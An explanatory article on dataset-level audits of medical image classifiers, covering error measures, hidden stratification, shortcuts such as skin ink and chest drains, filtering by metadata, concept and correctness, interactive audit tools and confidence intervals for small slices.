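# Auditing medical image classifiers for systematic errors with dataset filtering and concept-level explanation statistics

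## What does a dataset-level audit of a medical image classifier look for?

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a mole, and returns a number for how strongly the image suggests a given diagnosis. Most are neural networks, which learn from thousands of images with known diagnoses rather than follow rules that a programmer writes. An audit is a systematic search for the groups of images on which the classifier fails, and for the reasons it fails. A dataset-level audit covers a whole collection of test images at once, because a pattern of failure can only be seen by comparing many cases.

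A dataset-level audit looks for systematic errors, which recur in images sharing an attribute at a higher rate than in comparable images without it. Every classifier makes some mistakes, and an auditor learns little from a single one. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes an error, which may happen once, from a failure mode, which is a tendency to make similar errors under certain conditions. It also counts a correct answer as an error if the system reached it by a flawed process, because that process is likely to give wrong answers later. An auditor therefore collects explanations of the predictions as well as counting how many are right and wrong.

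### From a score to an error rate

The classifier gives each image a score, usually between 0 and 1. The prediction is positive for the disease if the score is above a threshold and negative if it is below. *ESR Essentials*, a guide to performance measures for radiologists (Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a score of 0.6, which is positive with a threshold of 0.5 and negative with a threshold of 0.7. Raising the threshold gives fewer false alarms but more missed disease, so the right setting depends on which does more harm. A score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of disease only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match the observed frequency of disease.

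The auditor then compares each prediction with the reference label, the diagnosis used to score it. This label may come from a specialist's reading, a biopsy or a written report, and it can be wrong. For an image with the disease, a positive prediction is a true positive (TP) and a negative prediction is a false negative (FN). For a disease-free image, a negative prediction is a true negative (TN) and a positive prediction is a false positive (FP). The usual performance measures are calculated from the counts of these four outcomes.

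| Measure | Calculation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all images | Share of all predictions that are right |
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of diseased images that the classifier detects |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | Share of disease-free images that it clears |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of positive predictions that are right |
| AUROC | Area under the curve of sensitivity against (1 − specificity), over all thresholds | Chance that a random diseased image scores higher than a random disease-free one |

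An AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. AUROC is useful for comparing models because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but a hospital has to run the classifier at a particular threshold and deal with the errors it makes there.

Accuracy is the easiest of these to misread. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a network to recognise cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on chest X-rays. On 22,281 test images it had an accuracy of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.94, but a sensitivity of only 0.47, so it missed more than half of the enlarged hearts. These figures imply that roughly 15% of the test images carried the diagnosis, so always answering "no" would have given an accuracy of about 0.85.

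Precision can also mislead, because it depends on how common the disease is. Klontzas and colleagues give the example of a tool that detects blood clots in the lung with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95%. If 3% of patients have a clot, the tool's accuracy is 95%, but 63% of its positive results are false.

### How an average hides a failing group

Sensitivity and AUROC are still averages over many images, and any average can hide a group of images on which the classifier does badly. If a classifier is right on 95% of 900 images and 45% of another 100, it gets 855 and 45 right, or 90% overall. The 90% doesn't show that the classifier does worse than a coin toss on a tenth of the images. If the failing group were only 20 of the 1,000 images, overall accuracy would be 94%, one point below what it would be with no failing group.

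Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022) argue in *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* that because large subsets dominate the overall measures, developers have to evaluate the relevant subsets separately and need the information that identifies them. This problem is worse in medicine because serious disease tends to be rarer than mild disease, so the overall measures may well hide poor performance on the patients with the most to lose.

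An auditor breaks the test set into slices. A slice is any subset of the test images that a filter or clustering method selects (not a cross-section of a scan). The other images in the comparison population are its complement. A subgroup is a slice that someone defines in advance from recorded attributes, such as women over 60. Many of these attributes are metadata, which are recorded facts about the patient or how the image was made, such as age, sex, scanner and hospital.

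The chest X-ray study shows that an audit can miss a difference in performance if it checks only one attribute. Sensitivity for cardiomegaly was similar in men (0.48) and women (0.46). Bissoto and colleagues also split the images by projection, the direction in which the X-rays cross the chest. The X-rays enter from the back in a posterior-anterior (PA) image and from the front in an anterior-posterior (AP) image, and AP images magnify the outline of the heart. Sensitivity was 0.59 on the 2,960 PA images and 0.46 on the 16,032 AP images.

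### Concepts, shortcuts and hidden stratification

Many of the things that can mislead a classifier are visible in the image but missing from the patient's record. A concept is something visible in an image that a clinician can name, such as an ulcer, a chest drain or ink on the skin. A concept annotation is a label, assigned by a person or a model, for whether the concept is present in a given image.

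In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) produced annotations of this kind for ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 magnified images of skin lesions. Annotators traced every ink mark by hand, and three reviewers checked the results. For rulers, a neural network made a first pass and people corrected it where needed. The team found ink marks in 621 images, rulers in 3,445, and vignetting, a dark circular border from the lens, in 9,187. The images with ink are about 2.5% of the collection, so a classifier could get every one of them wrong and still have an accuracy of 97.5%.

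Ink matters because it can serve as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the dataset without being evidence of the disease. Dermatologists often mark a lesion before a biopsy, and they biopsy the lesions that worry them. Rulers can be a shortcut for the same reason. *CAMEO* (2026) explains that clinicians measure the lesions they find suspicious, so a ruler in the picture is associated with malignancy whatever the lesion looks like. Training gives a network no information that the ink reflects the doctor's suspicion rather than the disease itself. The concern also applies to products in use. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (*JAMA Dermatology*, 2019) examined the effect of violet surgical ink on a melanoma classifier already approved as a medical device in Europe.

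Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, found the same shortcut without looking for it. They asked a general-purpose model that accepts images and text whether skin lesions were benign or malignant, and tested how a very large vocabulary of concepts affected the answer. "Tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin) were among the concepts that raised the probability of "malignant", but the images that best matched them showed blue and purple ink instead. When the researchers added such marks to pictures of plain skin, the probability of "malignant" rose. Including worked examples in the prompt removed the effect on lighter skin but not on darker skin. A shortcut may therefore operate in one group of patients and not in another, and a method may give a concept the wrong name.

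A dataset can contain groups on which a classifier performs differently but which neither metadata nor concept annotations mark. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. The label "lung cancer", for instance, covers solid and partly solid tumours, in the centre of the lung and at its edge, and a classifier may detect some of these far more easily than others. The standard approach in medical imaging is to slice the data by recorded attributes, which misses such groups according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026). Slice discovery attempts to find them by automatically clustering images and looking for groups with high error.

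### The table behind an audit

An audit works from a table with one row per image. Liu and colleagues list what an auditor has to gather for it: test images with their labels, the model's predictions, demographic and hospital information, and the output of any explanation tools. They give low priority to the complete training data because errors on training images often have little to do with errors in use. The example below uses invented numbers for a classifier that detects malignant skin lesions with a threshold of 0.5.

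| Image | Reference label | Score | Correct? | Age | Ink | Ulcer | Explanation value for ink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | malignant | 0.91 | yes | 71 | yes | yes | +0.30 |
| B | benign | 0.74 | no (FP) | 34 | yes | no | +0.41 |
| C | benign | 0.12 | yes | 45 | no | no | +0.03 |
| D | malignant | 0.38 | no (FN) | 66 | no | yes | +0.02 |
| E | benign | 0.66 | no (FP) | 52 | yes | no | +0.35 |
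| F | benign | 0.08 | yes | not recorded | no | not annotated | +0.01 |

Age is metadata, and the next two columns are concept annotations. The last column holds a concept-level explanation value, an estimate of how much the concept raises or lowers that image's score. Real tables have many more missing values than this one. For example, Bissoto and colleagues had pacemaker annotations for 200 of their 22,281 test images.

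Filtering the table gives the comparison at the heart of an audit. Both benign lesions with ink are false positives, and neither of the benign lesions without ink is. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) states the general condition as

e(S<sub>y,attr</sub>) ≫ e(S<sub>y,¬attr</sub>)

where e is the error rate, S<sub>y,attr</sub> is the set of images with reference label y and the attribute, and S<sub>y,¬attr</sub> is the set with the same label and without the attribute. Holding the label fixed matters. If the auditor compared all images with ink to all images without it, the two sets would contain different shares of malignant lesions, and some of the difference in error could come from that alone.

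The error rates show where the classifier fails, and the explanation column gives evidence about why. The most familiar explanation of a single image is a saliency map, which colours each pixel by its influence on the score. It can reveal that a text marker in the corner of an X-ray mattered. But Janizek and colleagues point out that it does poorly with properties that have no location, such as overall brightness, and cannot show which characteristic of a highlighted object mattered. To find patterns across a dataset, an auditor would also have to compare thousands of maps by eye. A concept-level value is a number with the same meaning in every row, so the auditor can average it over many images.

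Like accuracy, an average over the whole dataset can hide differences between groups. The mean value for ink is about 0.19 over all six images, but 0.38 among the false positives and 0.02 among the true negatives. Only the comparison between groups links the ink to the false positives, and that link remains a hypothesis until someone tests it, for example by adding or removing the ink.

### Four sources of subgroup failure

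Oakden-Rayner and colleagues proposed four causes that can contribute to a classifier doing worse on one group than another, and each shows up somewhat differently in the table.

One cause of systematic errors is too few training examples. A network trained on only a few images of a disease variant has little data from which to learn its appearance. In a classifier for hip fractures with an AUROC of 0.994, sensitivity was 0.981 over all 643 fractures but 0.911 on the 81 cervical ones, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. Rarity alone doesn't explain this gap, because sensitivity was 0.957 on the 29 subtrochanteric fractures, which are lower on the bone and were even rarer. *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images* reports a test in which a network trained on magnified skin images classified ordinary close-up photographs. Correct answers fell from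 279 to 241 out of 350, and the drop was disproportionately large for certain lesion types that were scarce in the training set.

Shortcuts are another cause. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) traces them to imaging protocols, scanner artefacts, demographic imbalance and hospital workflow. A classifier that relies on ink tends to raise false alarms on harmless lesions with ink and to miss cancers without it. One that relies on chest drains, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, can miss patients who have not yet been treated.

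Labels can also be wrong more often in one group than in another. The MURA dataset labels bone and joint X-rays only as normal or abnormal. A radiologist reviewed the images and found that only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease were labeled abnormal, compared with 92% of those with fractures. A classifier trained on these labels had an AUROC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 on degenerative disease. Wrong labels can train the network to give wrong answers and can also make correct predictions look like errors in testing.

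Finally, some cases are harder to classify. Sensitivity was 0.900 on the 38 hip fractures that the radiologist described as subtle. In mammography, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that architectural distortion, where breast tissue is pulled out of shape, often without a distinct lump, raised the risk of a missed abnormality. The effect remained after accounting for breast density, race and age.

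These causes often occur together. Degenerative joint disease has unreliable labels and is also faint on an X-ray, so one cannot tell from the AUROC of 0.76 how much each contributes. The distinction still matters because correcting the labels would help with the first cause but would not make the disease easier to see.

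## What does filtering by metadata, concept and correctness reveal?

A filter shows only the rows of the audit table that meet a condition. An auditor can filter by metadata (images from women), concept (images with ink on the skin) or correctness (images the classifier got wrong). Filtering by metadata or concept lets the auditor compare error rates between images with and without an attribute, while filtering by correctness lets the auditor look for what the errors have in common.

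### Filtering on an attribute

Metadata filters are the easiest to apply, because the hospital has usually recorded the patient's age and sex and the make of the scanner. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) used such filters to check six models that match chest X-rays with text. Performance generally differed more between age groups than between sexes or racial groups. Results for Asian patients and for patients aged 18 to 25 were often unusually high or low, perhaps only because these groups contained few diseased images.

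Metadata cover only what someone chose to record. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that failures often cluster in technical, anatomical or demographic slices that do not always match the metadata developers have. A concept filter can select images by anything visible in them, but only after someone has annotated the concept.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term "schema completion" for listing the important subclasses of a diagnosis in advance and labelling the test set for all of them. A professional body could agree on the list, which would make audits of different products comparable. But this kind of audit can find errors only in subclasses that someone thought to list. Labelling every subclass is also slow, and an older list may not include objects that new treatments introduce into images.

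For any attribute, error rates have to be compared among images with the same reference label. Suppose a test set has 300 melanomas and 2,700 benign lesions, with ink marks on 60 of the melanomas and 100 of the benign lesions. The classifier misses 20% of melanomas and raises a false alarm on 2% of benign lesions, with or without ink. It makes 14 errors on the 160 inked images (8.8%) and 100 errors on the other 2,840 (3.5%). Ink appears to more than double the error rate, although it makes no difference for melanomas or for benign lesions. The rate is higher because the inked images include a larger share of melanomas, which this classifier misclassifies more often.

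### Filtering on correctness

Now suppose ink does make a difference. Of the same 300 melanomas, 60 carry ink marks. The classifier misses 24 of these and 24 of the other 240.

| | Missed | Detected | All melanomas | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ink | 24 | 36 | 60 | 40% |
| No ink | 24 | 216 | 240 | 10% |
| Total | 48 | 252 | 300 | 16% |
| Share with ink | 50% | 14% | 20% | |

An auditor who filters on ink reads the table by row and finds a miss rate of 40% against 10%. An auditor who filters on correctness reads it by column and finds ink on half of the missed melanomas, but on only 14% of the detected ones. Bayes' rule, which converts a probability in one direction into the probability in the other, connects the two results:

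P(ink | missed) = P(missed | ink) × P(ink) / P(missed) = 0.40 × 0.20 / 0.16 = 0.50

Here P(ink | missed) is the share of missed melanomas with ink, and P(missed | ink) is the share of inked melanomas that the classifier misses. Dividing both sides by P(ink) gives a ratio of 2.5. Ink is 2.5 times as common among the misses as among all melanomas, and inked melanomas have 2.5 times the average miss rate. Images with an attribute over-represented among the errors therefore always have an above-average error rate.

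The share of errors can be interpreted only by comparing it with the 20% of all melanomas that carry ink. If half of all melanomas carried ink, we would expect ink on half of the misses even if it had no effect on the classifier. A high error rate can also mislead, because it may concern very few patients. If five melanomas lay under a tattoo and the classifier missed four, the miss rate would be 80%, but tattoos would account for only four of the 48 misses. The error rate is what matters to a patient with the attribute, while the share of errors indicates how much fixing the problem could improve the classifier overall. Reducing the miss rate for inked melanomas to 10% would cut the total from 48 misses to 30.

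Bayes' rule also reduces the annotation work. Once the reference labels exist, a computer can mark every prediction as right or wrong automatically, but a person may have to look for ink in each image. An auditor could annotate all 48 misses and a random 50 of the 252 detected melanomas, and estimate from the sample that 14% of the detected ones carry ink. The overall share with ink is then 0.16 × 0.50 + 0.84 × 0.14, or about 20%, and Bayes' rule recovers the 40% miss rate among melanomas with ink. This takes 98 annotations instead of 300, but adds some sampling error.

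The direction of the difference is a clue to its cause. A classifier that had learned ink as a shortcut would miss fewer of the inked melanomas. In the invented example, the classifier misses more of them, which would fit better with ink covering part of the lesion. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) cites the 2019 *JAMA Dermatology* study as showing that adding skin markings can flip a network's output.

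An auditor often starts with the errors, before any concepts have been annotated. In what Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call "error auditing", a person looks through the wrong predictions for a recognisable kind of image that is more common there than among the right ones. The auditor does not have to guess the problem in advance and then needs to annotate only the suspicious concept. But the method depends on the reviewer noticing the pattern, which would be hard to overlook if half of the misses contained ink but could easily pass for coincidence if four of 48 contained tattoos.

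### How quickly combined filters run out of images

Auditors can chain filters, but each one removes images. Of the 300 melanomas, 60 have ink, and the classifier misses 24 of those. If half of the 24 come from patients over 60, and a third of that half from one hospital, four images remain. Splitting 300 melanomas by five yes-or-no attributes produces 32 groups that average about nine melanomas and 1.5 misses each. Most attributes occur in far fewer than half of images, so many groups would be empty.

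When a chained filter returns only four images, a person can still look at them and form an idea of what might be wrong. Four is far too few to estimate an error rate, though, because a single image changes the rate by 25 percentage points.

This happens in large datasets too. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested a chest X-ray model on 21,770 images from the Spanish PadChest collection. Only 82 showed a pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Of those, 78 came from Philips scanners and four from Imaging Dynamics Company scanners. The AUROC was 0.801 on the Philips images and 0.852 on the others, but four diseased images were too few to calculate a confidence interval (a range of plausible values) for the second figure.

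The overall AUROC in that test was 0.875, higher than for either make of scanner. This can happen when the make of scanner predicts the label. The disease-free images came about equally from both makes, while nearly all the diseased ones came from Philips, so a model could raise its overall AUROC by scoring Philips images slightly higher, without ranking images any better within either make. With 82 diseased images this is only a suspicion, but an auditor would have no reason to suspect it from the overall AUROC alone.

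Sparse groups can also produce implausible results. *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models for Central Venous Catheter Assessment* compares doctors with general-purpose AI models on intensive care X-rays and splits the images by quality. For findings related to pneumothorax, the doctors' balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.773 on good images and 0.986 on poor ones. Poor images are unlikely to be easier to read, and the study advises caution because few positive cases remained after the split.

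### The chest-drain case

The best-known finding from this kind of filtering concerns pneumothorax and chest drains. A drain is a tube that lets the trapped air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a public network trained on the NIH dataset, which contains 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 findings. The network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87, close to the published result of the model it reproduced.

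A radiologist first used the correctness filter to look through examples of false positives and false negatives. Pneumothoraces without a drain were strikingly common among the false negatives. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set as having a drain or not, so the team could filter by that concept and measure the difference in performance. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. At a threshold with a specificity of 0.50, the network missed 1% of the cases with drains and 15% of those without.

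Precision was also higher with drains (0.90) than without (0.60). That comparison is harder to interpret, because precision rises with the number of diseased images in a group and 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain.

These differences matter because the network performs worse on the patients at greater risk. A patient with a drain has already been diagnosed and treated, and according to Oakden-Rayner and colleagues is at almost no risk of further harm from the pneumothorax. An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. A hospital that bought the network because of its AUROC of 0.87 would mainly want it for untreated patients, on whom its AUROC was 0.77.

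The filter doesn't prove that the network used the drains, because the cases without drains may be harder. Small untreated pneumothoraces are subtle enough for radiologists to miss, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the gap. Images without a pneumothorax can help separate the two explanations, since pneumothorax size can't affect their scores. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) found that their own networks gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with drains even when the reference label was negative. This is considerably stronger evidence of a shortcut, although some of those negative labels may be wrong.

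### Does the drain effect appear in other models?

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues repeated the test with networks trained on CheXpert, a collection of 224,314 chest X-rays. Two data science students labelled images for drains and discarded those on which they could not agree. The researchers then built three test sets, each with 300 pneumothoraces and 300 disease-free images without drains. All the pneumothoraces had drains in the first set, none did in the second, and half did in the third. The sets therefore differed only in which pneumothoraces they contained.

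Increasing the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images improved the results but didn't remove the gap in AUROC between cases with and without drains. The gap fell from 0.104 to 0.080 on CheXpert test images and from 0.171 to 0.156 on NIH images.

Sourget and colleagues found the same pattern in five of their six models, which scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher on cases with drains. The score is based on the curve of precision against sensitivity, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exception was CXR-CLIP, which performed at about chance level for pneumothorax in the study's main test, so its score had little room to fall.

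*Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) provides a counterexample. They tested Annalise CXR, a commercial product trained to detect 124 findings, on 2,557 X-ray studies that three chest radiologists had labelled. Removing every study with a drain reduced the number of simple pneumothoraces from 166 to 65, but the AUROC did not fall.

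| Study | Network and test images | AUROC with drains | AUROC without drains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues | Trained and tested on NIH | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues | Trained and tested on CheXpert (24,000 training images) | 0.847 | 0.767 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues | Trained on CheXpert, tested on NIH | 0.811 | 0.655 |
| Seah and colleagues | Annalise CXR, simple pneumothorax | not given (0.981 overall) | 0.986 |
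| Pedersen and colleagues | MedCLIP with added classifier, tested on NIH | 0.840 | 0.812 |

Seah and colleagues suggest that their product resisted the shortcut because its training labels included drains as a separate finding, which lets a network learn to distinguish a drain from a pneumothorax. Whether the patient was upright was the only attribute they examined that was not among the 124 findings, and it produced the largest drop (to 0.968 for patients lying down or half-sitting). This fits their explanation, but pneumothoraces are also harder to see in patients lying down. The study did not include the same network trained without the extra labels, so the explanation remains untested. The company that sells the product paid for the study and employed most of its authors.

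The gap of 0.028 for MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, is not comparable with the larger gaps in the table, because Pedersen and colleagues divided the disease-free images by drain as well. Their AUROC for the drain group compares pneumothoraces with drains against disease-free images with drains, so a program that detected only drains would score 0.5. In the test sets of Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, no disease-free image had a drain, so the same program would score 1.0 on the cases with drains. MedCLIP's small gap therefore doesn't show that it ignores drains. An auditor who filters on a concept has to decide whether to filter the disease-free images too, and should report the choice.

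The drain labels in the MedCLIP test are also somewhat doubtful. People had labelled drains only in the NIH pneumothorax cases, so the researchers used a network's labels for the rest. They checked five standout images by eye and found that three contained a drain the network had missed.

### Can drains explain a gap between men and women?

Filtering by sex had already revealed a puzzling difference in how well networks detect pneumothorax in men and women. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) trained networks on sets in which 0%, 50% or 100% of the patients were women. On the NIH dataset, the networks detected pneumothorax better in men with every training mix, including women only. On CheXpert, they detected it better in women.

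One suspected cause was breast tissue, which can leave the lungs underexposed on the X-ray. Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two fifths of each image, leaving only the part above the breasts, but the gap did not close. They also tested networks trained on one dataset with images from the other. Large gaps appeared only when the test images came from NIH, whichever dataset the network was trained on. They concluded that some unknown property of the datasets was responsible.

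Olesen and colleagues proposed that the property was the share of patients with chest drains. They used slice discovery to find groups on which their networks did especially well or badly, and compared how common other diseases and drains were in those groups. They then broke down existing drain annotations by sex.

| Dataset and reference label | Men with drains | Women with drains |
|---|---|---|
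| NIH, pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, no pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

If the networks treat a drain as a sign of pneumothorax, these differences in drain rates would produce performance gaps in the directions Weng and colleagues observed. On NIH, a larger share of men than women with a pneumothorax have a drain, which makes the condition easier to detect, so the networks should do better in men. They should do worse in men on CheXpert, where drains wrongly raise the scores of more disease-free men than disease-free women, as a share of each group.

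Olesen and colleagues tested the idea by balancing the suspected cause between the sexes. As an invented example, suppose a classifier detects 90% of cases with drains and 60% of cases without them, in both sexes. If 50% of the men's cases and 30% of the women's have drains, it detects 75% of cases in men and 69% in women. If the auditor selects test images so that 40% of cases have drains in each sex, it detects 72% in both. A gap with a different cause would remain after balancing.

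The researchers measured AUROC by sex on CheXpert over ten random splits of the data. The difference between men and women was statistically significant when drains occurred at their natural frequency (p < 0.001), but not when drains were equally common in both sexes (p > 0.1). They concluded that reliance on drains causes a large part of the gap.

That conclusion is plausible for CheXpert, but the experiment has limits. A non-significant result may mean that the gap has disappeared or become too small to detect with the available images, and Olesen and colleagues had drain labels for only 972 CheXpert cases. Balancing on drains also partly balances factors that accompany them, such as more severe illness. The best and worst groups also differed in their patients' other diseases, which the researchers name as another possible explanation but did not investigate.

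The case is weaker for NIH, where Weng and colleagues found the large gaps. The drain annotations that Olesen and colleagues used did not cover disease-free NIH images, and their balanced test covered only CheXpert. A rough calculation also suggests that drains in the pneumothorax cases would not be enough to explain those gaps. If a drain raises AUROC by 0.17, as in the network that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied, a difference of 6.7 percentage points between the sexes in how common drains are would produce an AUROC gap of about 0.01.

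Other studies do not settle the question. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues generally found higher AUROCs for women, both in test sets where every pneumothorax case had a drain and in sets where none did. This suggests that something besides drains contributed to the gap, but splitting sets of 600 images by sex leaves small groups, and they reported no significance test. Pedersen and colleagues found no notable difference between the sexes with MedCLIP on NIH data.

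Non-experts made many of the drain labels, and Olesen and colleagues warn that these may not be correct or representative, partly because annotators had discarded images they disagreed about. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues estimate that 80% of NIH pneumothorax cases have drains, but the share is 63% in Pedersen and colleagues' test set and less than 50% in the sample that Olesen and colleagues used. Differences in how the images were chosen may explain some of this variation.

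The 80% figure is also hard to reconcile with the AUROCs from the same study. If Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared both groups of pneumothoraces with the same disease-free images, the overall AUROC should be the average of 0.94 (with drains) and 0.77 (without), weighted by group size. That average would be 0.91 if 80% of cases had drains, but the reported 0.87 corresponds to about 60%.

Balancing a test set helps to find a cause, but it doesn't repair the classifier. A network that depends on drains will still do badly on untreated patients of either sex, even though a balanced test set would remove the difference between men and women from the results.

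### ECG cables and atelectasis

Olesen and colleagues applied the same method to atelectasis, in which part of a lung collapses. When they looked at images from the best and worst groups, the groups seemed to differ in how often ECG cables, the wires of a heart monitor, lay across the chest. They drew 100 images at random from each group and labelled them for cables themselves.

| Reference label | Cables in the worst group | Cables in the best group |
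|---|---|---|
| No atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
| Atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

A shortcut would produce this reversal between the two rows. If cables raise the score for atelectasis, the classifier will tend to raise false alarms on disease-free images with cables and miss the disease in images without them. Poor image quality would not easily explain this pattern, because cables that merely obscured the lungs should make the classifier worse on both diseased and disease-free images.

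The percentages are the share of images with cables in each group, like the columns of the ink table, and not error rates, because the researchers first grouped images by how well the network did and then counted the cables. Converting them to error rates would require the share of all images with cables, and the clustering also kept only the most extreme groups. Grouping first did keep the labelling manageable, at 400 images. Olesen and colleagues suggest that cables may explain a difference between men and women in atelectasis detection, but they report no balanced test of the kind they ran for drains.

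### Interactive tools for chaining filters

Some tools automatically recalculate the results each time an auditor adds a filter to follow up a suspicion. *Using ScrutinAI for Visual Inspection of DNN Performance in a Medical Use Case* (Görge, Haedecke and Mock, 2023) describes one such tool, first built for the car industry. The user loads a table of metadata, annotations and predictions, then selects rows by typing a query or marking points in a plot. The selection carries over to the other plots and to the images, which the user can view with the annotators' boxes or a saliency map. The user can also choose which columns serve as the reference label and the prediction, which makes it easy to switch to another radiologist's opinion.

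The researchers used ScrutinAI on a network that detects bleeding inside the skull and classifies it by type. Of their 490 CT scans, 13 showed an epidural bleed, which lies between the skull and the outer membrane of the brain. The network detected one of the 13. An auditor who saw only that figure might conclude that the network cannot detect epidural bleeds.

Many of these scans, however, had a high score for a subdural bleed, which lies just beneath the same membrane. In one example the researchers examined, the saliency map covered the right region. They kept "epidural" as the reference label, switched the prediction column to "subdural", and found that the network had flagged 11 of the 13 scans. The network was detecting the bleeding but mislabeling it, which calls for a different remedy, such as more training examples of epidural bleeds.

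A patient can have both kinds of bleed, in which case "subdural" is a correct answer. When the researchers filtered for scans labelled epidural but not subdural, seven remained. The other six had both labels, so even if the network flagged all six as subdural, it must also have flagged at least five of the seven. The network therefore does mistake epidural bleeds for subdural ones, although at least one radiologist had also reported a subdural bleed in four of those seven scans. Görge and colleagues note that seven cases are not representative.

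Concept-level explanations can also become part of the filter. *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) is a tool that lets people without expertise in AI browse the concepts that influence an image classifier. A user can start from a whole class of everyday photographs and move to a single misclassified one, for instance to see whether a snowy background led the network to mistake a white dog for a wolf.

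Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026), in *ExCritique*, combine a correctness filter with scores for the quality of written explanations. Their tool is for visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a picture and then explains its answer. It has not been used on medical images. Each explanation receives three scores between 0 and 1:

- Visual Fidelity is the share of the explanation's claims about the picture that a second model confirms.
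- Contrastiveness measures how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer over the alternatives.
- Concept Attribution is the share of the relevant visible concepts that the explanation mentions.

Concept Attribution measures whether the text mentions a concept, and the text can mention a concept that had no influence on the model's answer. This makes it different from the explanation values in the previous section's audit table.

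In a worked example, the user keeps only wrong answers with scores of 0.20 to 0.50 for Concept Attribution, 0.55 to 0.75 for Visual Fidelity and 0.80 to 1.00 for Contrastiveness, which leaves eleven examples. In one, the model had to identify which of two pictured solutions of equal volume had the higher concentration of green particles. It answered that the concentrations were equal, although one solution clearly contained more particles. The explanation strongly supported the wrong answer, with a Contrastiveness of 1.00.

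An auditor can easily read through eleven examples, but cannot tell from them alone whether this combination of scores is a warning sign. That requires removing the correctness filter and counting the correct predictions with scores in the same ranges. Similarly, the share of missed melanomas with ink means little without the share of all melanomas with ink.

The scores can also be wrong. In another example, the model described the relationship between a cow and a sheep as symbiotic when the correct answer was competitive. The explanation received a perfect Concept Attribution score because it mentioned both animals, so a filter for low scores on that measure would have hidden the error.

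Hossain and colleagues had 16 AI researchers and practitioners use both ExCritique and a spreadsheet-style interface that showed the same information without interactive filters. In ten minutes, participants flagged an average of 2.44 examples with possible problems using ExCritique and 1.69 using the spreadsheet (p = 0.04). They opened about the same number of examples with each, 6.25 and 5.56, so the filters seem to have helped them choose which ones to open. The researchers counted every concern a participant raised and did not independently check whether it was justified.

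## Does a subgroup difference come from the model, or from chance and case mix?

Any two groups of images will differ somewhat in error rate, even if the classifier works equally well on both. Chance alone produces gaps in small slices, and an auditor who searches many slices will probably find at least one gap that looks large. A gap can also come from case mix, the kinds of patients and disease in a slice. An auditor has to consider both explanations before reporting a gap as a fault in the classifier.

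### How much of a gap could be chance

Suppose a classifier detects 32 of the 40 melanomas in a slice. Its sensitivity on these images is 80%, but another 40 melanomas of the same kind would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. For a proportion, the auditor can use the Wilson interval:

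(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.8 and n = 40, the interval is (0.848 ± 0.133) / 1.096, or about 65% to 90%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), fails in small slices. If a classifier detects five melanomas out of five, that formula gives an interval of 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval is 57% to 100%.

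*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of confidence interval by simulating test sets from the outputs of 19 models on 12 classification tasks. With ten images, the Wilson interval for accuracy contained the true value close to 95% of the time, but it was typically about 50 percentage points wide. An interval 10 points wide typically required around 250 images.

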